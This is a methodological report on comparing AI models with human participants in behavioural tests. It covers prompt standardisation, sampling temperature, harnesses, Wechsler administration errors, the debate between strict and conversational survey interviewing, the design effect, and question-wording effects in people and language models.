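# Standardised prompts for comparing AI models and people in behavioural evaluations

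## What it means to give a person and a model the same test

A behavioural evaluation is a test that assesses a person or an AI model by what they say or do in response to set material. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time after training on very large amounts of writing. Ivanova (2024) points out in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* that until recently only people could use language flexibly enough to take a test in it. Researchers now give models tests of memory, reasoning and personality that psychologists wrote for people, and often compare the two groups' answers.

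In this report, a probe is one question, scenario or task. A script is the full set of probes, with the wording, order and follow-ups that the researcher fixes before testing begins, and a session is one subject's run through it. Standardisation means giving every subject the same material by the same procedure and scoring the answers by the same rules. Researchers standardise to achieve comparability, which means that a difference between two subjects' results reflects the subjects and not the way the researcher tested them.

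An invented script will serve as the example from here on:

- **Stage 1:** "You find a wallet with 200 pounds in an empty street. What do you do?"
- **Stage 2:** The tester reveals that the owner is rich and asks again.
- **Follow-ups:** "Why?" and "Are you sure?"

### Tendencies and abilities

The wallet script has no right answer. It tests what a subject tends to do, rather than an ability such as arithmetic. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and call these tendencies "propensities". Their battery covers 28 of them, from risk aversion to the need for power. They took the list from research on people so that readers can interpret a model's results through familiar concepts.

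The two kinds of test need different arithmetic. More of an ability is always better, or at least never worse, and the standard model in test theory has the chance of success rise steadily with it:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this curve does not suit tendencies, because too much of one can do as much harm as too little. Take their example of a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of one half, and 500 dollars with a probability of one in a hundred. On average the options pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars. An over-cautious subject takes the first and a reckless one the last, and only somebody in between picks the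 best bet. So they give each item a lower limit and an upper limit, b₁ and b₂, and multiply two curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The result rises to a peak and then falls, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. Someone still has to decide which answer counts as success. In the wallet case, that requires taking a view on how honest people ought to be, and a tester who wants to avoid doing so can only record which way each subject leans.

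Whether a test measures ability or tendency affects how one runs it. A tester of ability wants the subject's best effort, so practice and encouragement help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it successfully), and a subject with the competence may still score badly because the performance went wrong. A test of tendency has no best effort to bring out, and if the tester urges a participant to do well on the wallet question, the participant will start to wonder which answer the tester admires.

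Differences in ability can also affect the results of a test of tendency. A subject that misreads stage 2 will look indifferent to the owner's wealth. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy items to avoid this problem. They also object that many tests of tendency consist of "what would you do" questions, far from any situation with real consequences. The same objection applies to the wallet script, which records only what a subject says it would do.

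### How a probe reaches a model

Before a model can process stage 1, software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer or tester places before the conversation. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 published experiments. Its system prompt began with "You are a participant in a cognitive science experiment." and then required an answer in a fixed data format with no commentary. After that came the experiment's instructions as plain text, the material for the trial, and the question with its answer options.

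The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that after stage 1 the model gives 0.8 to a token that leads towards handing the wallet in and 0.2 to one that leads towards keeping it. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so it never picks the one that leads towards keeping the wallet.

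The tester partly chooses how varied a model's answers will be by setting its temperature, but people have no such setting. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models at temperature zero and took one response per step. Wu and colleagues left each model on its default settings and ran every trial ten times.

Memory works differently too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full history of the conversation with every request. To ask stage 2, the tester's software resends the system prompt, stage 1 and the model's first answer, followed by the new question. (A trial feature can store a conversation on Anthropic's side, but it lapses five minutes after the last request.) If the software leaves the history out, the model has no record of stage 1 when it answers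 stage 2. The interface also accepts a history containing answers the model never gave. A new conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones, so a tester can ask one model the wallet question a thousand times as if for the first time, which is impossible with a person.

The harness is the software that builds the prompts, manages the context and may give the model tools such as web search. A test therefore measures the model and harness together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system. It acknowledges the odd result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

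### What a human participant receives

Human participants receive a good deal of information besides the probe, most of it beforehand. For *Think Fast* (2026), a comparison of people and AI systems on benchmark tasks, volunteers read an information sheet and filled in a consent form. They learned that the researchers would compare their performance with that of AI systems, that some tasks might involve deception, and that they could stop at any time. The high-school students, doctoral students and engineers who took part in *AwarenessBench* (2026) received written instructions that limited the sitting to five hours, recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes, and allowed pen and paper, a calculator and an electronic dictionary, but no search engine or chatbot.

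The 50 people who played the strategic games in *M3-BENCH* (2026) received an hourly rate. A consent page told them the study's purpose, how long it would take, what it paid, and what data the researchers would record, including the time of each action. Reports can easily leave out such details, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires any report with human results to state how much time participants had and describe the resources available to them.

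A paid participant answering the wallet question knows that strangers will read the answer, that the pay is the same whatever they say, and perhaps that a machine is taking the same test. The hourly rate probably has little effect on their answer, but knowing that strangers will read it might have a large one. A model told in its system prompt that it is a participant in an experiment has only a small part of this context.

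Wu and colleagues go further than most to give people and models the same test. They write each experiment once, in a file that holds the instructions, material and answer options, and their software turns that file into both a web page for people and a prompt for models. The two versions still differ slightly. In their worked example, a person answers by moving a slider that starts at 50, whereas for slider questions a model is given the names of the two ends of the scale and asked for a number. To check the conversion, they reran 15 of the experiments with 521 online participants, whose average answers tracked those of the original participants well (a squared correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect). This is good evidence that the web page works for people, but it can't establish whether the prompt is the same experiment for a model.

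### The argument from identical probes

Most methodological advice pushes towards sameness. Ivanova's default is to recreate the same testing conditions for people and models, and to justify and report every departure. Burnell and colleagues want the same instructions, answer format and tools on both sides. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends similar tasks and prompts. Pressed further than Ivanova, at least, would take it, the reasoning becomes an argument with three premises:

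1. If the stimulus and the conditions are the same, differences in answers come from the subjects.
2. The same words are the same stimulus.
3. The same answers indicate the same trait.

Conclusion: identical probes give comparable results.

Premise 1 could fail because the same conditions can be harder for one group than for the other. A rigid answer format may trip up a model but give a person no trouble, which makes it an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires but isn't meant to measure. Premise 2 could fail because "you find a wallet" describes something that can happen to a person but not to a text model. It could also fail because a trivial change of wording may change one group's answers and not the other's. Premise 3 could fail because different processes can produce the same outcome. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same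 discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

The argument also has a logical gap. Premise 1 requires the same stimulus and the same conditions, but premise 2 provides only the same stimulus. Evaluators would have to match the conditions separately, and it is not obvious what that would mean for a person in front of a screen and a model behind a harness. Premise 3 relies on measurement invariance, roughly the idea that subjects with the same level of a trait answer an item alike whichever group they belong to.

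### Four things a researcher may compare

"Comparable results" is too vague. Suppose a scorer rates each wallet answer from 0 (keeps the money) to 10 (goes to great lengths to return it), and the results are as follows (all figures are invented).

| Subjects | Stage 1 average | Stage 2 average | Drop | Stage 1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 7 | 5 | 2 | anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| Model A, 100 sessions | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 every time |
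| Model B, 100 sessions | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 to 10 |

A researcher could compare the average scores, the ranking of the subjects, the spread of answers, or the effect of a manipulation, here the news that the owner is rich. If the system prompt, which only the models received, raises every model answer by 2 points, the averages are misleading, because model A would otherwise score 7, the same as the people. The ranking of the two models is still valid, since both gained the same amount, but their lead over the people is not. The effect of the manipulation is also still valid, because subtracting one stage from the other removes the 2 points. If the system prompt raised the answers at stage 1 only, model A's drop would be an artefact, and the measured effect would no longer be valid either.

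Wu and colleagues' main measure is the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's across the items of an experiment. It shows whether people and the model rate the same items high and the same items low, but it doesn't detect a difference in overall level. A model that rated every item 20 points above the human average for that item would still get a perfect score. The best model scored 0.59 on text experiments, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people, so there is a gap in the pattern of answers.

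When a manipulation is tested on both people and models, the size of its effect should be compared as well as the direction. In the Stroop task, a subject must name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. Hou and colleagues gave models a text version, with written labels in place of coloured ink. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy in both groups, but by much more in the models, whose average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Hou and colleagues also note, drawing on earlier research on people, that a reliable effect does not guarantee a reliable ranking of subjects. If nearly everybody shows an effect to about the same degree, there is little difference between subjects to rank them by.

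Spread is the hardest of the four to interpret. When Wu and colleagues sampled models repeatedly at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%, and this included models that followed the human averages fairly well. These percentages compare differences between people with differences between one model's answers when it is asked repeatedly with no memory of earlier sessions. No one has the matching figure for a single person, so the low percentages don't necessarily show that models lack human variety. Wu and colleagues got round this by asking each model to predict how a group of people would answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the human distribution that way, though the question had changed from what it would do to what people would do.

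## How psychology and survey research standardised their instruments

Psychologists and survey researchers wrote rules for the examiner as well as questions for the subject. An examiner who explains a hard word and nods at a good answer gives a different test from one who does neither, even if both read from the same page. Examiners often broke the rules. Survey researchers have also argued since at least 1990 about the strictest rule, which forbids interviewers to explain what a question means. Its critics think it makes answers less comparable.

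### What a Wechsler test fixes

The Wechsler scales are intelligence tests that an examiner gives to one person at a time. The WAIS is for adults and the WISC for children, and each consists of a dozen or more short subtests. Some test general knowledge or vocabulary, and others require the person to copy a pattern with coloured blocks or finish a puzzle.

*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) quotes the manual's instructions for the general-knowledge subtest of the WAIS-III, the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The examiner reads each question aloud exactly as written. If an answer is unclear, the examiner may say "Explain what you mean" or "Tell me more about it", but may not ask leading questions or spell a word out. If the person seems to have misunderstood, the examiner repeats the question without explanation.

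The manual fixes the rest of the procedure too. Every examiner uses the same blocks and pictures and applies the same time limits. The person's age usually determines where a subtest starts, and if the person fails the first items, the examiner goes back to easier ones. The subtest ends after a set number of failures in a row. If the examiner continues past that point, the person can earn points that other people had no chance to earn.

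Open answers also need scoring rules. If the question were how a bus and a bicycle are alike (an invented item), the manual would list sample answers with their scores, perhaps two points for "they are both means of transport", one for "they both have wheels" and none for "you can ride them". The examiner compares the answer with the samples and, where the manual requires it, asks the person to say more before scoring.

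All of this matters because of the norms. A raw score of 50 points means little until one knows how other people score, so the publisher first gives the test to a large sample and uses the results to build tables for each age group. The tables work in several steps, but the idea is roughly

IQ = 100 + 15 · (x − M) / S

where x is the person's raw score, M the average in the norm group and S its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Take M = 50 and S = 10. Somebody who scores 50 gets an IQ of 100. Now suppose a kind examiner explains the difficult words, which is worth 4 points. The same person gets an IQ of 106, and nobody who reads the report can tell that the examiner supplied the extra 6. If the publisher's own examiners had explained the words when they tested the norm group, M would have been 54 and the IQ would be 100 again. So the norm belongs to the procedure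 as much as to the questions.

The main American reference on testing is *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014), which the national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement publish together. It covers norms and test administration and scoring in separate chapters, but a tester can't use norms without standard administration and scoring, because a norm table only allows comparison with people who took the test in the same way.

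For the same reason, typing IQ test questions into a chat window usually can't show that a language model has an IQ of, say, 130. The people in the norm group listened to an examiner, handled real blocks and worked against a stopwatch. The number of correct answers still describes the model's performance, but the table for converting it into an IQ doesn't apply.

### How often examiners depart from the manual

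Loe, Kadlubek and Marks (2007), in *Administration and Scoring Errors on the WISC-IV among Graduate Student Examiners*, examined 51 record forms that graduate students had completed during their training. They found errors on 98% of the forms, with an average of 25.8 per form. Inexperience does not seem to fully explain such errors. Oak, Viezel and colleagues (2019), in *Wechsler Administration and Scoring Errors Made by Graduate Students and School Psychologists*, examined 295 forms from students and practising school psychologists and concluded that errors "are the norm, not the exception".

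Some errors, such as forgetting to write down an answer, may leave the score correct, so a count of errors doesn't show how much harm they did. Belk, in *WISC-III Administration, Clerical, and Scoring Errors Made by Student Examiners*, found that students' errors had affected the overall IQ score on two thirds of the forms. This is worrying because the score can help decide what kind of schooling a child gets.

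Apart from failures to record an answer, Belk found the most errors in the Comprehension, Vocabulary and Similarities subtests. In all three, the person answers freely, and the examiner has to judge the answer on the spot and decide whether to ask for more. Detailed rules evidently don't remove the need for judgement, and errors are most common where the judgement is hardest. In response to such evidence, Roberts and Davis (2015) argue in *Assessment of a model for achieving competency in administration and scoring* that examiner training should be based on evidence.

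### The rules of the standardised survey interview

Surveys face a similar problem on a larger scale, since dozens or hundreds of interviewers may put the same questions to thousands of people. The best-known defence of strict rules is Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione's *Standardized Survey Interviewing* (1990). Houtkoop-Steenstra, in *Interaction and the Standardized Survey Interview*, sets out their four rules for interviewers:

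- Read every question exactly as worded.
- If an answer is incomplete or inadequate, ask for more without steering the person towards any answer.
- Record answers without using discretion.
- Give no positive or negative reaction to what the person says.

Fowler and Mangione apply the second rule strictly, counting any follow-up that the person could answer with "yes" or "no" as steering. If the person doesn't understand a term, the interviewer may read out a definition when the questionnaire supplies one. Otherwise the interviewer tells the person to answer according to their own understanding. Fowler and Mangione also provide a short opening speech that explains the procedure and asks people to speak up if they are unclear about what is wanted, although those who do may well get no explanation.

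Survey interviewers break their rules too. Houtkoop-Steenstra cites Brenner's 1982 analysis of tape recordings, in which more than 30% of the questions were not asked in the required way. In a Dutch study by Smit, interviewers who had to read out a list of possible answers left some out 42% of the time. This is partly because people start answering before the list is finished, and it would be odd to carry on reading. Fowler and Mangione themselves mention that interviewers like to be considerate and feel that the rules get in the way.

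### Interviewer variance and the design effect

Statisticians have a good reason to want interviewers to behave alike. Suppose k interviewers each carry out m interviews, so that there are n = km answers. Call the total variance of the answers σ², and let ρ be the share of it that is due to differences between interviewers. One interviewer may sound impatient, for instance, and get shorter lists of purchases from everyone she calls. Taking an average over k interviewers divides their part of the variance by k. The remaining part comes from the respondents, and taking an average over n answers divides it by n. The variance of the survey's average is therefore

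ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without interviewer differences, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. Interviewer differences multiply this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect.

Even a small ρ can make a survey much less precise. With 50 interviews per interviewer and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 1,000 interviews by 20 such interviewers is then only about as precise as 505 interviews would be if interviewers had no effect on the answers. If half the respondents say "yes", the usual margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

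Hiring 100 interviewers to do 10 interviews each would reduce the design effect to 1.18, and the survey would be worth about 847 interviews. Standardised interviewing is meant to lower ρ instead. Training the original 20 interviewers until ρ falls to 0.01 would reduce the design effect to 1.49, and the survey would be worth about 671 interviews.

The same formula can be applied to tests of AI models. Suppose a tester runs the wallet script in 1,000 sessions, all under one system prompt. If a different but equally reasonable system prompt would have shifted the answers, the sessions are like survey interviews all conducted by one interviewer. Using ρ = 0.02 for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, so the 1,000 sessions give about as much information as 48 independent ones. Another million sessions under the same prompt would hardly help, because the effective sample size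 can never exceed 1/ρ, or 50. Ten system prompts with 100 sessions each would give an effective sample size of about 336. The correction is unnecessary if the tester cares only about that one system prompt, but most published claims about a model are more general.

The formula leaves out any error that all the interviewers share. If they all read out the same confusing question in the same neutral voice, ρ could be zero and the survey's average could still be badly wrong.

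### The objection that the same words can mean different things

Confusing questions are common. Houtkoop-Steenstra describes a study in which William Belson asked 59 people, all in the same words, how many days of the week they usually watched television. The question also specified weekdays and weekends, daytime and evening. A second interviewer then checked how they had understood it. Fourteen people hadn't taken it as a request for a number. Fifteen took "watch television" to mean having the set on, five took "you" to include their family, and 28 understood "usually" in a way Belson hadn't intended.

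Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, attribute these troubles to the rules of standardised interviewing, which rely on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it, such as asking what a question means or correcting a misunderstanding. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, conclude that researchers should standardise meaning instead of wording. They add that supposedly neutral follow-ups are not neutral, because when an interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you", the person will naturally assume that their own interpretation is the intended one.

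A government interviewer asks a woman who babysits for three families whether she had more than one job last week. Under the official definition she had only one, because people in her line of work commonly have several employers. She doesn't know that, and a strict interviewer won't tell her. Another babysitter with the same working week may give the opposite answer, and the survey will then show a difference between them that doesn't exist.

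### Testing the two methods against each other

Schober and Conrad tested the objection in an experiment published in 1997. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober's first report of the experiment, describes the method. Twenty-two professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews with paid volunteers in a laboratory. They asked 12 questions from government surveys about work, housing and purchases. The volunteers answered on behalf of fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions that the interviewers couldn't see. Because the government had published definitions of the key terms, the researchers knew the right answer in every case.

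Half the cases were easy and half were hard. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. In the easy version, the floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which clearly counts as one. In the hard version, the room had only one fixture, but the official definition requires two.

All the interviewers learned the definitions and read the questions exactly as worded. Eleven then followed the strict rules, which allowed only neutral follow-ups. The other eleven could say whatever they thought would help the volunteer understand the question as its designers meant it, whether or not the volunteer had asked for help. The volunteers in this second group were also told beforehand to ask for help when they needed it.

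The table shows these results and those of a later group of Census interviewers whom Schober, Conrad and Fricker asked to work as usual.

| Method | Accuracy, easy cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 97% | 28% | 3.41 minutes |
| Free to explain | 98% | 87% | 11.47 minutes |
| Normal practice | 98% | 36% | 4.26 minutes |

The method made a very large difference in the hard cases and none in the easy ones. The researchers built the hard cases around ambiguities in the definitions, so the figure of 28% shows how low accuracy can fall when a person's circumstances don't fit the question neatly. It is not an estimate of how often ordinary surveys get things right.

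However, the flexible interviews took more than three times as long. Much of the extra talk was unnecessary, since interviewers and volunteers used over four times as many words even on the easy questions. The interviewers couldn't see the floor plans, so they couldn't tell which cases were easy.

Schober and colleagues also tested compromises, adding groups whose interviewers could explain a term only when asked, or had to read the official definition aloud instead of paraphrasing it. Accuracy in the hard cases fell between the two extremes. Across all five methods, each extra minute of interview was associated with a gain of about 7 percentage points in accuracy. Waiting for people to ask isn't enough, because someone who is confident of the wrong interpretation has no reason to ask. When help was available, the volunteers asked for it in only 47% of the hard cases.

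The interviewers in the table's last row, who worked as they normally did, departed from the strict rules on about a fifth of the questions. One never departed from them, and three did on at least a third of the questions in each interview. In hard cases where they departed from the rules, accuracy was 79%. That figure should be treated with caution because there were only 11 interviewers and they chose when to step in. But the interviewers who broke the rules more often got more accurate answers in the hard cases, which fits poorly with a theory that treats rule-breaking as a source of error.

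### The household study

A laboratory experiment with deliberately awkward cases can't show how often such cases occur in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore had 20 professional interviewers call 227 people at home and ask about their actual housing and purchases. Each person answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart, with a different interviewer each time. The first interviewer always followed the strict rules. The second also followed them for 118 people, chosen at random, but could explain the questions freely to the other 109.

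The researchers had no official records to check the answers against, so they used two indirect measures. The first was the share of answers that changed between the two interviews. When both interviews were strict, 11.0% changed, which is about normal for people's memory and attention, compared with 21.8% when the second interview was flexible. The second measure was the share of purchases listed to support a "yes" that fitted the official definitions. It was 57% in both the first and second strict interviews, and 95% in the flexible interviews.

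One woman said in her first interview that five people lived in her home, and then mentioned a sister who was away at college. The interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she said five again. A week later, a different interviewer explained that people away at school didn't count, and she changed her answer to four.

Neither measure is conclusive alone. A new method might change people's answers without improving them, and people might list the right purchases and still get the final answer wrong. Together the measures are fairly convincing, because the changes went in the right direction. Of the purchases that flexible interviews led people to add, 90% fitted the definition, compared with only 21% of those they led people to drop.

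Conrad and Schober acknowledge that some of the improvement in the flexible interviews may come from an announcement at the start. People heard that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, and that they should ask if they had the slightest doubt. The improvement probably didn't come from people asking questions, though, because in the 35 pairs of interviews that the researchers transcribed, interviewers clarified 143 questions and had waited for a request in only 6 cases.

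### What defenders of standardisation can reply

Fowler and Mangione worried mainly that interviewers who explain questions will sometimes mislead people. In the household study this rarely happened. The five flexible interviewers explained definitions for 121 of the questions that the researchers checked, and got 116 right. But the interview was short, and they had only ten questions to master. Conrad and Schober concede that a larger team of interviewers with a long questionnaire might not do as well.

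A defender could also argue from the design effect that each interviewer will explain things differently, which raises ρ. The household study couldn't settle this, because calculating ρ properly requires every interviewer to have a representative set of respondents, and Conrad and Schober had no control over that. They found no significant differences between interviewers by a cruder method, but with five interviewers on each side, only a large difference would have shown up. Better evidence comes from a national experiment with face-to-face interviews, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018). Flexible interviewing again improved the answers, and it did not often or substantially increase the similarity of answers collected by the same interviewer.

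Better piloting would fix some of the questions without any need for improvisation, but not all of them. When people misunderstood the question about "expenses for moving", 94% of the misunderstandings were about whether their own transport costs counted or whether the question covered people who moved without professional help. Rewriting the question to ask about professional movers only would deal with nearly all of them. The furniture question can't be fixed this way, because its definition has 26 parts, people went wrong on 23 of them, and a question that covered all 23 would be unreadable.

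The defenders do have a point about cost. Suppose a budget pays for either 1,000 strict interviews of 5 minutes or 556 flexible ones of 9 minutes (the median lengths in the household study), with no other expenses. Each interviewer does 50 interviews, and half the population would truthfully answer "yes". Let ρ be 0.02 for the strict interviews and, to be pessimistic, 0.04 for the flexible ones. The random error in the result is then about 2.2 percentage points for the strict survey and 3.6 for the flexible one. If people understand the question perfectly, the strict survey is clearly better. But if misunderstanding shifts the strict survey's result by 5 points, its typical total error is √(2.2² + 5²), or about 5.5, and the flexible survey is clearly better. The two surveys are equally accurate when the shift is about 3 points.

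Whether to allow explanations depends on how often people misunderstand the questions, which researchers usually don't know in advance. The household study suggests that people misunderstand ordinary factual questions often enough that anyone who wants to forbid explanations should have to justify it. The case for allowing explanations is weaker when a question's terms have no official definition.

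### Applying this to people and models

The wallet script leaves open questions that a careful person might ask, such as whether the wallet contains an address or whether "an empty street" means that nobody will ever find out. If the tester answers only some people's questions, participants take different tests. A web page that accepts only a rating avoids this, as does a system prompt that rules out commentary, like Wu and colleagues'. But then neither people nor models can ask for clarification, and their misunderstandings stay hidden. This is stricter than Fowler and Mangione's approach, which let interviewers repeat the question.

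Survey researchers would try to find misunderstandings before the real test begins. Belson's method of asking people afterwards what they took each phrase to mean is slow but not difficult, and a few dozen people would be enough to reveal the common problems with a script this short. A tester can similarly ask a model, in a separate session, to restate the question and list its assumptions. This is weaker evidence because the restatement and the answer come from different sessions, and a model could restate the question perfectly but still respond to some other feature of it. People's accounts of what they were thinking are also fallible, but they at least describe the occasion on which they answered.

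Once the common misunderstandings are known, the simplest remedy is to put the missing facts into the script for everybody: the wallet contains an address, and nobody else is in sight. Where that would make the text too long, a fixed definition that subjects can consult is a reasonable compromise. Conrad and Schober tried this with a computerised questionnaire, in which people clicked on highlighted words to see what they meant, and some were very willing to do so. Everyone who opens such a definition reads the same text, which removes the risk of an interviewer getting it wrong. (What a tester may say after an answer raises further problems, which call for rules of their own.)

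Test administration needs checking even when a program does it. A program avoids some human errors, such as skipping a question out of politeness, but it can leave stage 1 out of the history or cut off a long answer, and it will then repeat the mistake in every session. Human examiners' mistakes vary from one person to the next, so they tend to show up as inconsistencies, whereas a program's consistent mistake looks like a finding about the model. Loe and colleagues found examiners' errors by going through completed forms, and a tester can do the equivalent by reading a sample of the exact text that reached the model. Someone also has to score the free answers to "What do you do?", and the Wechsler studies suggest that human examiners will make mistakes most often in this step.

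The idea of a correct understanding is the hardest thing to carry over. The survey experiments worked because a government department had defined what counts as furniture. There is no such definition of how rich the wallet's owner is, and explaining it may influence the answer. If the tester says that the owner wouldn't notice the loss, some people will take that as permission to keep the money. Conrad and Schober limited their claims to factual questions on uncontroversial subjects, since it was unclear whether anyone could explain an opinion question without influencing the response. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, later found that explanations improved answers to opinion questions as well as factual ones, so the limit may be less severe than Conrad and Schober feared. A tester who does explain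 should write the explanation once and give it to every subject, human or model. The explanation may still affect one group more than the other, and the only way to find out is to run the script with and without it.

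## Exact wording and its effects on people and models

"You find a wallet" and "you come across a wallet" seem to mean the same thing, so a researcher who compares people with models will normally pick one without thinking about it and use it for both groups. If people and models react differently to a change in wording, that choice could determine which group looks more honest.

### What counts as the same question

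A wording effect occurs when a researcher rewords a question without intending to change its meaning and gets different answers. The effects of other changes to a probe deserve separate names because they can have different causes. Suppose the wallet script offered four answers, from keeping the money to tracking down the owner. Labelling them 1 to 4 instead of A to D would change the format, and reversing them would change the option order. Raising the sum to 2,000 pounds would change the meaning, so different answers would be reasonable.

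The format of a question can affect people as well as models. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1985 experiment in which people used one of two scales to report how much television they watched each day. The top answer was "more than two and a half hours" on one and "more than four and a half hours" on the other. People who got the lower scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours, apparently because they took the scale as a guide to what is normal.

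The definition of a wording effect depends on the researcher's intentions, which is a weakness because a researcher may mean to keep the question the same and fail. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that factual questions have true values that can be found from another source, at least in theory, so a researcher can check which wording brings people closer to the truth. Opinion questions have no such values, so anyone who claims that two of them are the same question is relying on judgement.

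### Wording effects in people

In the best-known wording experiment, from 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. A "no" to one question should mean the same as a "yes" to the other, yet 62% would not allow the speeches and only 46% would forbid them. Each person answered only one question, but presumably at least 16% would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* reports Rugg's explanation that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

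Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in a project that tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Rugg's effect was one of ten that replicated consistently, and it did so across ten countries and seven languages.

Another of the ten was Tversky and Kahneman's framing problem from 1981. People imagine their country faces a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. Programme A will save 200 people. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. In the other version, 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. People tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

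This may not be purely a wording effect. "Will save 200 people" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live. The two versions would then differ slightly in meaning, and choosing differently wouldn't necessarily be inconsistent.

Klein and colleagues also replaced "the United States" with the name of the participants' own country, since for someone in Turkey the original text would have described a disaster abroad instead of one at home. So even a project devoted to exact replication changed the wording where this was needed to preserve the meaning.

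Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did the most to turn such findings into a research programme. Their *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006) archives the data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys. In one experiment, some Americans said whether somebody who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town, and others said whether such a person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%.

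Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, tried this experiment on 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words had an effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but no significant effect in France, the United Kingdom or the four Nordic countries. The researchers think the word "freedom" only matters where people value freedom highly. Approval rose by 3.8 percentage points in the countries whose national anthems mention freedom, and by 0.2 points in the rest. With only 11 countries, though, many other explanations would fit equally well. Between 79% and 94% of people also approved without the extra words, which left little room for an increase.

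The two wordings give different comparisons between countries. With "the freedom" added, approval rose by 5.8 points in Taiwan and fell by an insignificant 0.9 points in France, which shifted the difference between them by nearly 7 points. Comparisons within countries can also change, because where the extra words had an effect, it was weaker among highly educated people. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) had already reported that the tone of a word could affect conclusions about how opinions relate to education, and that combining several questions into an index doesn't adequately solve the problem.

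The order of the countries hardly changed, though. The correlation between approval rates under the two wordings was 0.90, so a researcher who only wanted to know which countries were most tolerant could have used either.

### Early results on models

Researchers soon found that language models reacted to changes that most people would ignore. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues showed that performance varied widely with trivial features of the prompt's layout, such as the type of separator, spacing and capitalisation. Larger models had the same problem. These are effects of format rather than wording, but they made researchers doubt any result from a single prompt.

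In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the wording effects known from people also occur in models. They took questions from an American opinion survey and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. Some modifications are known to affect people's answers, such as swapping "allow" for "forbid" or inviting agreement. Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. The researchers asked nine models each question 50 times.

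None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five effects tested, and all nine changed their answers in response to typing errors. Chat models, which had received extra training based on people's ratings of their answers, reacted less than the basic versions to the changes that affect people, but generally reacted more to typing errors.

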